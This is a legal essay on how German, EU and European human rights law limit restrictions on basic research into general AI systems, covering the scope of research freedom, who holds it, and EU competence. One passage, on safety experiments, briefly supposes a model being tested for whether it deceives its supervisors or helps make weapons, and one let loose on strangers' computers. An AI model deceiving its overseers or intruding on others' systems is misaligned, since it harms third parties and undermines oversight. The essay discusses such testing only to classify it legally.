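# Constitutional limits on restricting basic research into general AI systems

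## Freedom of research as a constitutional right

Freedom of research is the right to choose scientific questions and methods, carry out investigations and share the results. In the United States, researchers rely mainly on free speech protections for this right. Germany, Austria, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Finland and Switzerland guarantee freedom of science in their constitutions, and the European Union does so in Article 13 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

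These guarantees matter for artificial intelligence because a government that fears advanced AI can either regulate the systems that companies sell or restrict the work of building and studying them. Restricting that work usually means restricting research. This is unusually hard to justify in Germany, because the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, protects research without naming any ground on which the state may limit it.

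### The text and its history

Article 5(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, in the English text from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), begins, "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." Its only other sentence requires lecturers to be loyal to the constitution but places no such condition on research.

Freedom of research is unusual in having no stated limits. Article 5(1) protects opinion, the press and broadcasting, but Article 5(2) subjects "these rights" to general laws, the protection of young people and personal honour. A government that wants to restrict a newspaper can therefore rely on a general law, but it cannot apply the limits in Article 5(2) to a laboratory. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (Starck, 2006) notes that the Basic Law sets out the limits of each right separately, so the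 limits of one right cannot be transferred to another. Lawyers call a right unreserved when its text names no ground for limiting it. Only other constitutional values can limit such a right.

Article 142 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919 had already declared science free, but this did not protect it after 1933. The National Socialist regime rewrote the universities' constitutions, imposed the leader principle on them and founded a league of lecturers to bring academic life into line. This experience of a state that decided what science was for is the usual explanation for the strong wording of the 1949 Basic Law. The framers also made the right binding on the state as directly applicable law under Article 1(3), as Krüper and Hatun (2026) point out in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit*.

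Researchers under National Socialism were also perpetrators, who experimented on prisoners in concentration camps.

The framers wrote no express limit on research in response to those crimes, but they separately guaranteed human dignity (Article 1) and life and bodily integrity (Article 2(2)). Many of today's limits on research come from those guarantees.

### The ruling of 1978

The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) gave its best-known account of the freedom in a 1978 decision (BVerfGE 47, 327). The case concerned the university law of the state of Hesse, which obliged academics to consider the social consequences of their findings. The Court upheld the duty but interpreted it narrowly, and explained why the freedom exists. *The Scope and Limits of Academic Freedom*, by the Berlin law professor Calliess, paraphrases the explanation in English: science "ultimately serves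 state and society best" when ideas of usefulness and political expediency do not steer it. Baer, who wrote about the passage while she was a judge of the Court, adds that science has a specific unpredictability. The Court has since repeated its reason, for example in a later university case, where it described science as a field of autonomous responsibility.

This is an argument from consequences, since it justifies free research by its long-term benefits to society. But the Court did not make protection depend on the expected benefit of each project, because officials would then have to judge usefulness in advance, which the freedom is meant to prevent. Research that might do enormous damage is therefore not excluded from the start, even though it seems to fall outside the reason for protecting research. A court considers the possible damage later, when it weighs the freedom against other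 rights.

The same ruling allowed that weighing, since it gave research no automatic priority over life and health. Researchers may not override their fellow citizens' rights to "life, health and property", especially in experiments, according to the ruling as quoted by Heldrich (2015) in *Die zivilrechtliche Haftung für Schäden durch wissenschaftliche Betätigung*. Heldrich, whose text goes back to a 1987 lecture, saw no difference here between basic and applied research, or between universities and industry.

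His example is a university institute in Hesse that from 1969 imported bee colonies from India, Afghanistan and Pakistan for experiments. In 1977 the institute found a parasitic mite in its hives, and soon afterwards a neighbouring beekeeper lost all his colonies. In 1985 a Frankfurt court ordered the state to pay damages on a claim of 25,000 marks, although even specialists in Germany had not known of the disease before 1977. Freedom of research did not exempt the institute from ordinary care, and it should have examined the bees before importing them because the mite was common in the Asian species.

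### How the state can limit an unreserved right

Damages are awarded only after harm has occurred, so a state that wants to prevent harm has to restrict the research beforehand. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG zu Gewicht und Reichweite der Forschungsfreiheit* (2023) sets out the conditions. The restriction must protect something that the constitution also protects. It needs, in principle, a basis in a statute, so a ministry cannot simply order a laboratory to stop. It must also preserve as much as possible of both research freedom and the interest it conflicts with, a balance German lawyers call practical concordance.

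A capable legislature can usually meet the first condition. Public unease about a field of science and the wish to save money are not constitutional values, but the Basic Law is broad, and most aims can be connected to a value it protects. Calliess lists animals, the environment and the fundamental rights of third parties among the goods that can limit research. In *"...that nature is the ultimate bioterrorist"*, the legal scholar Trute objects to how easily such connections are now made. Trute sees the unreserved guarantee as a boundary that a security debate without limits of its own has been eroding since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The objection has some force. Once "security" counts as a constitutional value, however vaguely it is defined, the absence of a limitation clause makes little difference, and the protection of research depends entirely on the balancing.

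The facts of the 2023 case help show how much protection balancing can give. A psychology professor had interviewed prisoners about Islamist radicalisation and promised them confidentiality. Investigators suspected one of the prisoners of belonging to a foreign terrorist organisation, and a judge ordered a search of the professor's offices for the recording of that prisoner's interview. A higher regional court approved the search, calling the burden on research insignificant because the interview was already over.

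The Bundesverfassungsgericht seriously doubted that the seizure of the professor's interview recording was justified. It reasoned that the damage went well beyond one recording because future interviewees would stay silent, and that freedom of research carries more weight the more a field depends on confidentiality. Effective criminal justice also has constitutional rank, but preventing crime rationally requires knowledge of how people radicalise, which the seizure would make harder to obtain. These remarks did not decide the case, because the professor's complaint failed on a question of deadlines. The reasoning still carries over to any field in which risky research also produces the means of protection, and AI safety research is an obvious candidate.

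### Proportionality in a laboratory

German courts do this balancing with a fixed test called proportionality. A measure must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it (suitability), be the least restrictive of the equally effective options (necessity) and not do more harm than good (appropriateness). Krüper and Hatun sum up the last step with the German saying about firing cannons at sparrows.

Suppose a university laboratory wants to grow an airborne bacterium that causes pneumonia, to learn how it becomes resistant to drugs. Parliament passes a statute that allows such work only in sealed rooms with filtered exhaust air. The statute makes the research slower and more expensive, so it is an interference with freedom of research, which the state must justify.

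A court would start with the statute's aim. Protecting staff and neighbours from pneumonia qualifies, since Article 2(2) protects life and health. The court would then ask whether filters bring that aim closer, even if imperfectly. To decide whether filters are necessary, it would compare them with the alternatives. However cheap face masks are, the state would have to settle for them only if they protected the neighbours just as well. Finally, the court would weigh a building bill and some months of delay against the risk of an outbreak that doctors could not treat, and it would uphold the statute.

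A ban on growing the bacterium would have the same aim as requiring sealed rooms, and it would certainly be suitable. Sealed rooms are milder but, strictly speaking, less effective, because a ban also removes the small risk that the filters leave. The dispute therefore moves from necessity to the last step, where the loss is now a whole line of research, including the treatments it might have produced. There is rarely an alternative to a total ban that is milder and exactly as safe, so much depends on how a court weighs a small remaining risk.

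The Court applied these steps to an actual technology in its ruling on the Genetic Engineering Act. The Act required anyone who cultivated genetically modified plants to report the plot to a register three months before sowing, and part of the register was open to the public online. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) accepted the aims of informing the public and monitoring effects on health and the environment. It found the register suitable, and necessary because no authority already had comparable information. It left the legislature a margin of assessment (room to judge uncertain facts and predictions), so only an alternative that was evidently as effective and less burdensome would have counted against the law.

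Most of that analysis concerned the farmers' personal data. The Court spent only two sentences on plots that served science. It agreed that the duty to report affected Article 5(3), but found that the restriction "does not carry great weight" against the opposing interests. The ruling is good authority that the state may require researchers to report risky work, but much weaker authority on what the state may forbid.

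### Training runs, weights and frontier models

Applying this right to AI requires knowing what the research physically consists of. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It turns text into numbers, combines them through multiplication and addition with billions of other numbers, called model weights, and produces a prediction, such as the next word. The weights determine how the model behaves.

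A training run, rather than a programmer, sets a model's weights, which start out random. In the basic version, a program feeds the model a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, which for the largest models takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Further rounds of training then reward the model for helpful answers or solved problems.

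A frontier model is a general AI system (one that can do many kinds of intellectual tasks) whose capabilities are at or beyond the current limit. A model at the frontier this year may no longer be there next year, so a statute meant to cover such models needs a measurable criterion, such as the amount of computation used in training.

Two features of AI models matter for the law. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Developers also cannot tell what a model can do by reading its weights, so they have to train it and then test it. A training run at the frontier is therefore an experiment with a partly unknown outcome, and it also produces the model that a company may later sell.

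### Rules on research and rules on products

A product rule applies when someone wants to offer something to customers. In EU law, the usual trigger is placing a product or model on the market, which means making it available there for the first time. A requirement that a model pass certain safety tests before a company offers it to the public is a product rule. A research rule applies to the work itself, whether or not anyone sells the result. A statute that forbids training runs above a certain size without a permit binds a university group that plans to publish its findings and delete the weights, just as it binds a company.

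Which right a court applies can depend on whether a rule restricts research or products. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act restricted both. Its duties of care for people who handled approved products, mostly in commerce, fell mainly under occupational freedom (Article 12 of the Basic Law). The Bundesverfassungsgericht required only that rules on how people practise an occupation be proportionate and supported by "sufficient reasons of public interest". For research plots, the Court applied Article 5(3), which protects freedom of research and requires the opposing interest to have constitutional status. The same burden can therefore be easier to defend when it falls on products than when it falls on research.

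Product rules also have gaps. In the same ruling, the Court noted that market approval could not replace the register, because the approval procedure covered whoever first sold a modified plant and gave no information about who was growing it or where. A rule that applies only to the market could similarly miss an AI model that a company trains and uses only inside its own laboratories. A legislature concerned about what happens before release has to regulate the training run, which for a company is usually both research and product development.

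## What counts as research, and who can claim the freedom

Before a court can weigh research against safety, it has to decide whether the activity is research and whether the person complaining holds the right. Lawyers call the activities and persons that a right covers its scope of protection. Whether a large training run falls within that scope matters because the state needs stronger grounds to restrict research than to restrict business.

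### A serious and planned attempt to find the truth

The definition German courts use comes from a dispute over university committees. In 1971 Lower Saxony gave academic staff, students and other employees a larger say in running its universities, at the professors' expense (German History in Documents and Images, *Der Streit um Mitbestimmung und Gruppenuniversität*). According to Geis, in *Konstante im Wandel* (2023), 398 academics lodged a constitutional complaint. On 29 May 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court restored the professors' decisive influence over research and appointments (BVerfGE 35, 79). Meinel, in *Das erste Hochschulurteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom Mai 1973*, ranks the case among the most disputed in the Court's history.

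To decide the case, the Court defined science under the Basic Law as everything that in content and form is a serious and planned attempt to find the truth. Geis explains that the Court derived this definition from the fact that scientific knowledge is never complete. Since any result may later turn out to be wrong, the state cannot protect only researchers who are right. The Court said the freedom of science includes the choice of question, the principles of method, and the evaluation and dissemination of results.

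The words "serious" and "planned" exclude very little. The law professor Gärditz collects the later case law in *Universitäre Industriekooperation, Informationszugang und Freiheit der Wissenschaft* (2019), an expert opinion on a German university's contract with a foundation close to the drug industry. A study can be one-sided, ignore opposing views or use a poor method and still fall under Article 5(3). It loses that protection only if it systematically fails the standards of science, for example by presenting a fixed opinion as a finding.

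Freedom of research also does not cover misconduct. A researcher who invents data or suppresses inconvenient measurements is not trying to find anything out, and the Federal Administrative Court treats gross negligence in core scientific duties the same way. In one of Gärditz's examples, which fits AI companies rather well, researchers cannot invoke freedom of research for work in which they deliberately ignore signs that a product is risky to avoid a possible delay to its release.

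The definition does not mention danger. The 1973 case concerned seats on committees, and the judges had to distinguish science from other activities, not safe science from unsafe science. Several scholars have since tried to add a safety condition to the scope of the freedom.

### Proposals for a narrower scope

A reasonable argument for a narrower scope is that it would give parliament more room to act and require the Constitutional Court to rule less often. If an unreserved right covers a great deal, almost every conflict ends in balancing, where the Court has the last word. The Court leaned toward a narrower scope in 2002, though not for research, in two decisions about government warnings against a religious movement and against contaminated wine.

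Under one proposal, Article 5(3) covers only the responsible use of freedom. A court would then have to turn an ethical judgment into a legal threshold without any statute to guide it. This works worst in new fields, where no common ethical view exists yet. Some AI researchers consider trying to build ever more capable general systems reckless, while others consider it urgent. A judge applying this test would have to take a side before parliament had voted. Limits set through an open legislative process are easier to justify in a society that disagrees about ethics.

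Another proposal would protect the scientist's question and intellectual work but not the experiment. Its supporters argue that science has no claim to special legal status. But planned experiments have been central to natural science since Galileo, and without them the freedom would mean little to a chemist or a virologist. It would mean even less to people who study large AI models, who would be free to think about a new design but not to train and test it.

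The most tempting proposal is to exclude research that may harm other people, which is correct for deliberate intrusions. In 1984 the Constitutional Court refused to let the "sprayer of Zurich", a graffiti artist who painted on other people's walls, rely on artistic freedom. By the same logic, a scientist could not take a neighbour's dog for an experiment and claim protection under Article 5(3).

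A laboratory accident is different because the researcher does not want it, it may never happen, and the same experiment may protect people's health. Freedom of art again offers a comparison. A production of Wagner's *Tannhäuser* in Düsseldorf upset some spectators so badly that they needed care, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the staging was not art.

A court has reason to give more weight to the possible harm from an experiment that could start a pandemic than to the harm from an opera, but it should still balance that harm against the freedom of research. To exclude risky research from the scope of that freedom, the court would first have to estimate how likely the harm was and what the work might be good for, which is the same weighing done earlier and with less structure. It would then still have to test the restriction against a weaker right, such as occupational freedom, so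 excluding the research would not simplify the case.

The Constitutional Court has broadly taken the wide view. In its 2010 ruling on the Genetic Engineering Act (BVerfGE 128, 1), it treated field trials with modified plants as protected research despite the risks to others, "at least" for experimental research at universities. The Court probably added this qualifier to avoid a question that the case did not raise, as courts often do, though it may have been keeping open the option of a narrower scope for risky experiments in companies. The 1973 definition is based on what people do, not where they work, so an unstated exception for industry would fit badly with it. Still, a company that wants to rely on the 2010 ruling for a dangerous experiment has to argue by analogy.

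### Basic research, applied research and products

Basic research is work done mainly to gain new knowledge, without a specific practical use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a practical purpose. Product development mostly uses existing knowledge to make or improve something people can use. A study of why larger models suddenly acquire new abilities would be basic research, and a search for a cheaper way to train them would be applied research. Adjusting a finished chatbot to give shorter answers would normally be product development.

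The Basic Law does not distinguish between basic and applied research. Gärditz points out that medicine and engineering are hard to imagine without practical aims, and that Article 5(3) covers them as long as they pursue scientific knowledge of their own. Research can also be motivated by profit, so a pharmacologist who hopes to get rich from a patent is still doing research. Selling the patent afterwards is a separate act, which falls under the weaker rights to occupational freedom and property.

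Gärditz gives three reasons for extending the freedom to research with a commercial motive. Protecting only selfless work would turn an individual freedom into a duty to serve the public. Knowledge can be useful to society whatever drove someone to find it. University researchers also have selfish motives, such as reputation, salary and the prospect of a permanent post, so a rule against self-interest would leave the freedom mainly to people rich enough not to need an income.

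The distinction that matters in constitutional law is therefore between applied research and product development, and Gärditz interprets research broadly. Work loses protection when it consists entirely of giving a product features that the market wants. It remains protected if it needs new, scientifically valid knowledge, even as an intermediate step. Routine production tests are not research if nobody intends to learn anything beyond the test result.

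Gärditz argues that the freedom covers unpublished work, because researchers must be free to decide whether and when their results are ready, and because nobody knows at the start of an honest project whether it will produce anything worth publishing. But he excludes scientific methods that a company uses purely internally, for instance to improve a product, and never intends to open to discussion among specialists. These positions are compatible in theory, but the distinction depends on what people intended at the outset, which a court will find hard to establish. An AI company that publishes some of its findings but keeps its best training methods secret could be either covered or excluded.

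### The export license for the bird flu paper

The Basic Law does not distinguish basic research from other research, but some statutes do. The EU's dual-use regulation requires a license for exporting listed goods that have both civilian and military uses, and for exporting the technology needed to develop or produce them. Technology includes information, so sending a document abroad can be an export. The regulation exempts information already in the public domain. It also exempts "basic scientific research", which it defines as "experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim.

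The best-known test of this definition involved Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, who had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. He wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, but the Dutch government told him that he needed an export license before sending the manuscript. Fouchier applied under protest and received the license in April 2012. The medical center then challenged the requirement in court, arguing that the paper was basic research.

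The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. It reasoned that making the virus transmissible through the air was a practical aim, so the exemption for basic research did not apply. It also rejected the exemption for public information, because Fouchier had combined known methods in a new way and obtained new results. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons.

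This reasoning is hard to apply because almost every experiment tries to bring something about. Fouchier's team wanted to make a virus airborne to learn which genetic changes were enough. If a court looks only at the immediate goal, very little laboratory work is basic. Looking at the purpose behind the goal raises another problem, because virologists usually justify such work by its value for vaccines and for monitoring outbreaks, which are also practical aims. Stressing these benefits would help researchers when a German court balances their freedom against risk, but it would weaken their claim to an exemption for basic research.

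In July 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the Haarlem court's judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a license. The Haarlem court's reading of "basic scientific research" is therefore an example of how a judge may approach the definition, but not a binding precedent. The current regulation, from 2021, keeps the definition.

An AI researcher would meet the same difficulty under a statute that exempted only basic research. Suppose a group trains a model to test whether a certain method improves its planning. The group gains both new knowledge about learning and a model that plans better, so lawyers could truthfully describe the project as a study of learning or as the development of a better model. Such a statute should at least specify whether research qualifies by its immediate result or by the purpose for which people want that result.

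### Who can claim the right

Freedom of research under Article 5(3) belongs to everyone who does research independently. Gärditz stresses that no degree or post is necessary. Professors, doctoral students, undergraduates and amateurs who work at home all hold the right if their work meets the definition of research. Foreigners hold it too, whereas Article 12 reserves occupational freedom for Germans.

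People who only support research do not hold the freedom of research. Gärditz mentions managers, librarians, foundations that pay for projects, and laboratory assistants who follow instructions without scientific judgment of their own. Whether someone holds the freedom depends on their actual work rather than their job title, so a technician who designs part of an experiment does hold it.

Universities, including private ones, also hold the right. Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons, including companies, as far as the nature of each right permits. Gärditz reads this strictly, arguing that a company can claim freedom of research only if its internal rules guarantee the research department real scientific autonomy and give researchers an effective say in scientific matters. He thinks that this hardly ever happens and that it is hard to reconcile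 with German company law, under which management runs the business.

Other German lawyers think private companies hold the freedom even without meeting this condition. Their view is simpler to apply, and it avoids the odd result that a company gains or loses a constitutional right when it reorganises a department. But Gärditz has a point that the freedom protects judgment independent of outside interests, and a board that can stop a project for commercial reasons subjects the researchers' judgment to such interests.

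The disagreement matters less for a state ban on research than it first appears, because a company's scientists may have a right under Article 5(3) even if the company does not. If a statute stops their experiments, they can complain themselves, provided they had enough freedom in their work. The company can also complain under occupational freedom and property. Its position would be weaker only if its researchers did not want to sue or merely carried out instructions.

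Foreign companies face a further obstacle, because Article 19(3) refers to domestic legal persons. A company is domestic if its actual centre of administration is in Germany, regardless of who owns its shares. In 2011, in a case brought by an Italian furniture maker, the Constitutional Court extended the provision to companies based in other EU countries, because EU law forbids treating them worse than German ones.

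Companies from outside the EU remain excluded, though they can claim procedural rights such as the right to a fair hearing. In 2018 the Court rejected a complaint by the American law firm Jones Day, whose Munich office prosecutors had searched during the Volkswagen diesel investigation. The Court ruled that the firm did not qualify because its head office was outside the EU and its Munich office was not independent enough to count as a domestic legal person.

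Most of the leading AI companies are headquartered in the United States. An American AI company with a branch in Munich would probably be treated as Jones Day was. A German subsidiary that really runs its own affairs from Munich would count as domestic, though on the strict view it would still have to show that its researchers were autonomous. Researchers in either office would keep their personal rights even if their employer's complaint failed.

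### Four cases from AI

Suppose a doctoral student invents an algorithm for training language models and tests it on a university's computers. This is protected research, even though the algorithm has an obvious practical use. Gärditz treats a doctorate as inherently independent scientific work, and a student who does the experiments at a company can still invoke the freedom against the university. The protection covers the idea, the test runs and the publication, and it would still apply if the student planned to found a company with the algorithm.

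A company's largest training run, meant for next year's product, is harder to classify. If the developers are trying out new methods, the run is hardly manufacturing. They have to study the resulting model before they can turn it into a product, and under Gärditz's test, knowledge that serves as an intermediate step is enough for the work to count as research. If the company simply repeats a known recipe with fresher data, the work looks much more like production. The size of the run is little help in deciding, since a run can be routine or original whatever it costs.

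Whether someone can claim the freedom may also differ from person to person within a single training run. The scientists who decide what to vary and how to interpret the results can claim it. The technicians who keep the chips running usually cannot, and the company itself perhaps cannot. A statute that forbids every training run above a certain size will therefore restrict at least some protected research, so it has to satisfy Article 5(3) even if most of the runs it stops are commercial.

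The third case is a safety experiment in which researchers deliberately give a model dangerous abilities, or remove its safeguards, to see whether it will deceive its supervisors or help someone make a weapon. Article 5(3) covers the experiment as long as harm to others is a risk of it and not its method. If the researchers run the model on isolated computers, a court would weigh the risk later, when deciding whether a restriction is justified. If they let the model break into strangers' computers to see how far it gets, they are deliberately using other people's property, as the sprayer of Zurich did, and the experiment falls outside Article 5(3) from the start.

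Not all safety work is research, though. A team that develops a new way to detect deception is seeking knowledge, but running standard tests before each release, only to see whether the model passes, is closer to the routine product testing that Gärditz excludes. Those tests become research when a strange result leads the team to ask why the model behaved as it did.

That leaves research by AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks largely on their own. The Frankfurt law professor Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2022) writes in *Die Regulierungsperspektive von KI/BigData in der Wissenschaft* that freedom of research includes the choice of methods, and that AI is a method. A biologist who has agents search for drug candidates and then judges the results is doing research, just as a biologist using a microscope is.

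AI agents hold no rights. Spiecker genannt Döhmann sees no reason to treat AI in research as a legal person, and argues that scientists who use an AI system remain at least jointly responsible for it. That argument concerns data protection law, but it would be strange if researchers could claim research freedom for what their agents do without also being responsible for it.

It is less clear whether the freedom applies when people contribute almost nothing. Agents can now choose experiments, run them and write up the conclusions. This makes it harder to maintain the doubt Spiecker genannt Döhmann expressed in a 2022 chapter that AI could become independent enough to be more than a tool. Spiecker genannt Döhmann also questions there whether letting a machine produce chance findings without any hypothesis deserves protection, since such work is hardly "planned". An agent that forms and tests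 hypotheses does have a plan, but the plan may not belong to any human being, and only human beings and their organisations hold the right.

When the head of a research institute lets the staff choose their own questions, the staff hold the freedom of research for those projects. If AI agents replace the staff, nobody holds it unless the head still makes scientific decisions. Someone who sets the goal, checks the methods and evaluates the results has a good claim to it. The claim is weaker for someone who orders "a better model" and receives one a month later, because that person acts more like a customer.

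No German court has decided when research delegated to a machine still counts as the scientist's own. A cautious court would probably presume that it is protected, because delegating work to a machine is itself a choice of method. But a statute requiring scientists to supervise agents that develop new AI models would interfere only slightly with the freedom of researchers who already do this. Researchers who don't would have to show that the research is theirs before they could claim the freedom.

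## Which rights apply: German, EU and European human rights law

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law binds German lawmakers, but much of the law on AI comes from the EU. Where EU law fully determines a rule, researchers in Germany usually have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of the Basic Law. The Charter gives lawmakers more grounds for limiting research than the Basic Law does.

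### Article 13 of the Charter

Article 13 reads much like its German counterpart. It provides that the arts and scientific research are "free of constraint" and that academic freedom must be respected. The difference is that Article 52(1), a general clause on limiting the Charter's rights, allows the EU to limit freedom of research by law if the limit is proportionate and respects the essence of the right. The limit must also protect the rights of others or serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises.

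An unreserved right such as Article 5(3) of the Basic Law can be limited only to protect other constitutional values, whereas EU law also allows limits that serve objectives of general interest. This makes little difference when lives are at stake, since both systems protect life, but it matters more for lesser aims. Suppose a legislature capped the computing power used for AI training to keep electricity cheap. The EU has an energy policy, so it could plausibly call this an objective of general interest. Cheap electricity is not a value of the Basic Law, so the German parliament would have to justify the cap in some other way, perhaps by the duty in Article 20a to protect the natural foundations of life.

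The official explanations to the Charter, which appear beside the text in FRA's *Article 13*, complicate this comparison. They derive the right mainly from freedom of thought and expression, and add that it may be subject to the limitations authorised by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 permits limitations only for a closed list of aims, which does not include cheap electricity. The explanations are not law, but courts use them to interpret the Charter. It is unclear whether the explanations narrow Article 52(1) for research. This uncertainty hardly matters for dangerous AI research, because the list includes public safety and health.

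The Charter always binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. This is one reason there are so few rulings on Article 13. Kosta (2026), in *Setting the Scene*, writes that courts, EU institutions and scholars long paid the article almost no attention, and that its content is still being worked out.

### The Central European University case

The Court of Justice of the EU gave its main account of academic freedom in *Commission v Hungary* (C-66/18), decided on 6 October 2020. The case concerned a 2017 amendment to Hungary's higher education law, under which a university from outside the European Economic Area could operate in Hungary only if Hungary had a treaty with the university's home state and the university also taught students in that state. The amendment affected the Central European University in Budapest, which was accredited in New York.

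Hungary argued that the rules prevented deception and ensured the quality of teaching. The Court found that neither aim justified the rules, partly because Hungary could block a treaty by declining to sign it. It found that Hungary had breached world trade rules, EU market freedoms and the Charter, including Article 13. By the time of the judgment, the university had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna, in 2019.

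The Court described academic freedom broadly, as including freedom of expression and of action, and the freedom to conduct research and distribute knowledge without restriction. It also has an institutional side, and the Court objected that the Hungarian law could deprive universities of the "autonomous infrastructure" they need for research. AI researchers could use that phrase to argue that a rule cutting a university off from large computers interferes with academic freedom, even if its scientists may still write whatever they like.

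But the ruling gives little guidance on dangerous research. The Court rejected Hungary's justifications, so it never had to weigh research against a real risk. The case also concerned universities, so the Court left open how far a company's laboratory can rely on Article 13. A company could in any case invoke the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16, but the Court has treated that freedom as relatively easy to limit.

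Later case law has not filled the gap. In *Cilevičs* (C-391/20, 2022), the Court considered a Latvian law that required universities, with some exceptions, to teach in Latvian, but it decided the case under the freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business or institution in another member state. Predicting how the Court would treat a ban on certain AI experiments therefore requires reasoning from its general case law on proportionality.

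### Two decisions on the right to be forgotten

On 6 November 2019 the German Federal Constitutional Court settled when it applies the Basic Law and when it applies the Charter. The two cases, *Right to be forgotten I* and *II*, were about old information on the internet.

One complaint came from a man convicted in Germany in 1982 of murdering two people. Long after his release, a search for his full name still brought up reports on the case in the free online archive of the magazine *Der Spiegel*. EU data protection law applied, but it let member states make their own rules for journalism. The Constitutional Court therefore applied the Basic Law, and the man won. The court presumed that the Basic Law would normally also provide the protection that the Charter requires, unless there were concrete signs that it did not.

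The other complainant, a company manager, had appeared in a television report about unfair treatment of employees and wanted Google to stop listing it under her name. The Constitutional Court rejected her complaint. It used the Charter as its standard of review, which it had never done before, because the rules on search engines were the same throughout the EU and left Germany no room to vary them. If each country applied its own constitution to those rules, they would no longer be uniform.

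Which rights apply depends on how much discretion the particular provision leaves to member states, not on whether the law is a regulation or a directive. A regulation on AI could set detailed conditions for a permit and let each state decide whether universities need one. The Charter would then govern the conditions, and the Basic Law would govern Germany's decision about its universities.

The Basic Law retains a limited role even where EU law is uniform. The Constitutional Court refrains from applying German fundamental rights only as long as the EU generally protects fundamental rights effectively. It also reserves the power to disregard EU acts that violate the core of the German constitution or clearly exceed the EU's powers. In May 2020 it used this power on the second ground against a European Central Bank bond-buying programme, although the Court of Justice had approved it.

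### Whether the EU has the power to restrict research

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it competence. A rule made without competence is invalid even if it fully respects Article 13 of the Charter, and under Article 51(2) the Charter's fundamental rights do not create new competences.

Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU act on research, in particular through research programmes, but its action must not prevent member states from exercising their own powers. Articles 179 to 182 set the goal of a European research area in which researchers, knowledge and technology circulate freely, and provide for funding programmes, cooperation and coordination. Article 182(5) also allows laws necessary to create this area.

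These provisions are a poor basis for restricting research. The EU can refuse to fund a line of research, but Article 4(3) seems to rule out a ban on privately or nationally funded work, because the ban would stop Germany from permitting research it wants to permit. A power meant to help knowledge circulate would also be an odd basis for forbidding an experiment.

The stronger candidate for a legal basis is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. The AI Act mainly rests on it. The limits of this power come largely from a dispute about tobacco. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising, in a case brought by Germany (C-376/98). The Court held that differences between national laws were not enough to justify a measure, which must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition.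 It found that banning advertising on ashtrays and parasols used in hotels did not help trade in those products.

A rule on training runs could pass this test even though it applies before anything reaches a market. In the *Titanium dioxide* case (C-300/89, 1991), the Court accepted the internal market power as the basis for a directive on industrial waste, because different national rules on waste gave manufacturers different costs. Safety rules for AI training could have the same effect. If France required expensive security measures and Ireland did not, companies that compete for the same customers would have a reason to train their models in Ireland. This argument also covers a model that a company uses only internally, if it helps the company develop things it sells.

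The argument is weak for a university group that wants to publish its findings and delete the weights. The group has no customers or competitors in the ordinary sense, so the EU has little distortion of competition to remove. Supporters of a uniform rule could still cite the second tobacco advertising case (C-380/03, 2006), where the Court held that an internal market measure does not need an actual link with trade in every situation it covers. They could add that an exception for universities would encourage companies to move their riskiest runs there, and that stolen weights can cross a border regardless of who trained them.

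EU law on animal experiments offers some support for this wider reading. A 1986 directive covered experiments for developing and testing products, but not basic research. Its successor, Directive 2010/63, is based on Article 114 and does cover basic research, including at universities. Its preamble justifies harmonisation by citing barriers to trade in products whose development involves animal experiments, but this hardly explains why the directive should cover basic research, such as studies of memory in mice. EU lawmakers have thus been willing to use Article 114 this broadly, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether they were right to do so.

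Other EU laws rest on different legal bases. The directive on work with genetically modified microorganisms in closed facilities (2009/41) rests on the EU's power over the environment, which includes protecting human health. The dual-use regulation that applied to the bird flu paper rests on the power over trade policy, since it governs exports. Neither power is well suited to regulating an AI training run inside the EU. Article 352 could fill a gap if the measure served one of the EU's objectives, but it requires a unanimous vote in the Council, and the German government may agree only after the German parliament has passed a statute authorising it to do so.

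Article 114 can therefore probably support a training rule for companies that also covers universities to prevent evasion. A law aimed at research that nobody intends to sell would be much more vulnerable. Opponents would argue that the EU was regulating science under the pretext of regulating the market, and the Court of Justice's reasoning about tobacco advertising on ashtrays would support them.

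### The European Convention and the right to science

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Germany and every other EU member state, has no article on science. The European Court of Human Rights protects researchers mainly through freedom of expression in Article 10. Under Article 10(2), a restriction must have a legal basis, pursue one of the listed aims, and be "necessary in a democratic society".

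The leading case is *Mustafa Erdoğan v Turkey*, decided on 27 May 2014. Erdoğan, a law professor, had published an article sharply criticising the Turkish Constitutional Court for dissolving a political party. Some of the judges sued, and Turkish courts ordered Erdoğan, the editor and the publisher to pay damages. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10. It said that courts must carefully scrutinise restrictions on academics' freedom to research and publish their findings, and it extended academic freedom to controversial opinions that academics express within their field. The Court of Justice relied on this judgment in the Hungarian case.

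*Erdoğan* was about an article, though, so the court did not need its remark about carrying out research to decide the case. *Gillberg v Sweden* (2012) shows how little Article 10 may offer when a dispute concerns research but not speech. Gillberg, a Swedish professor of child psychiatry, had promised confidentiality to the families in a study and refused to give the files to two outsiders who had won access in court. Sweden convicted him of misusing his office. He claimed a right under Article 10 to withhold the material, but the Strasbourg court held that Article 10 did not apply. The German Constitutional Court gave confidentiality far more weight in its 2023 remarks on the interviews with prisoners. Someone who wants to run an AI experiment can cite *Erdoğan*, but the Strasbourg court has not yet held that Article 10 covers an experiment as such.

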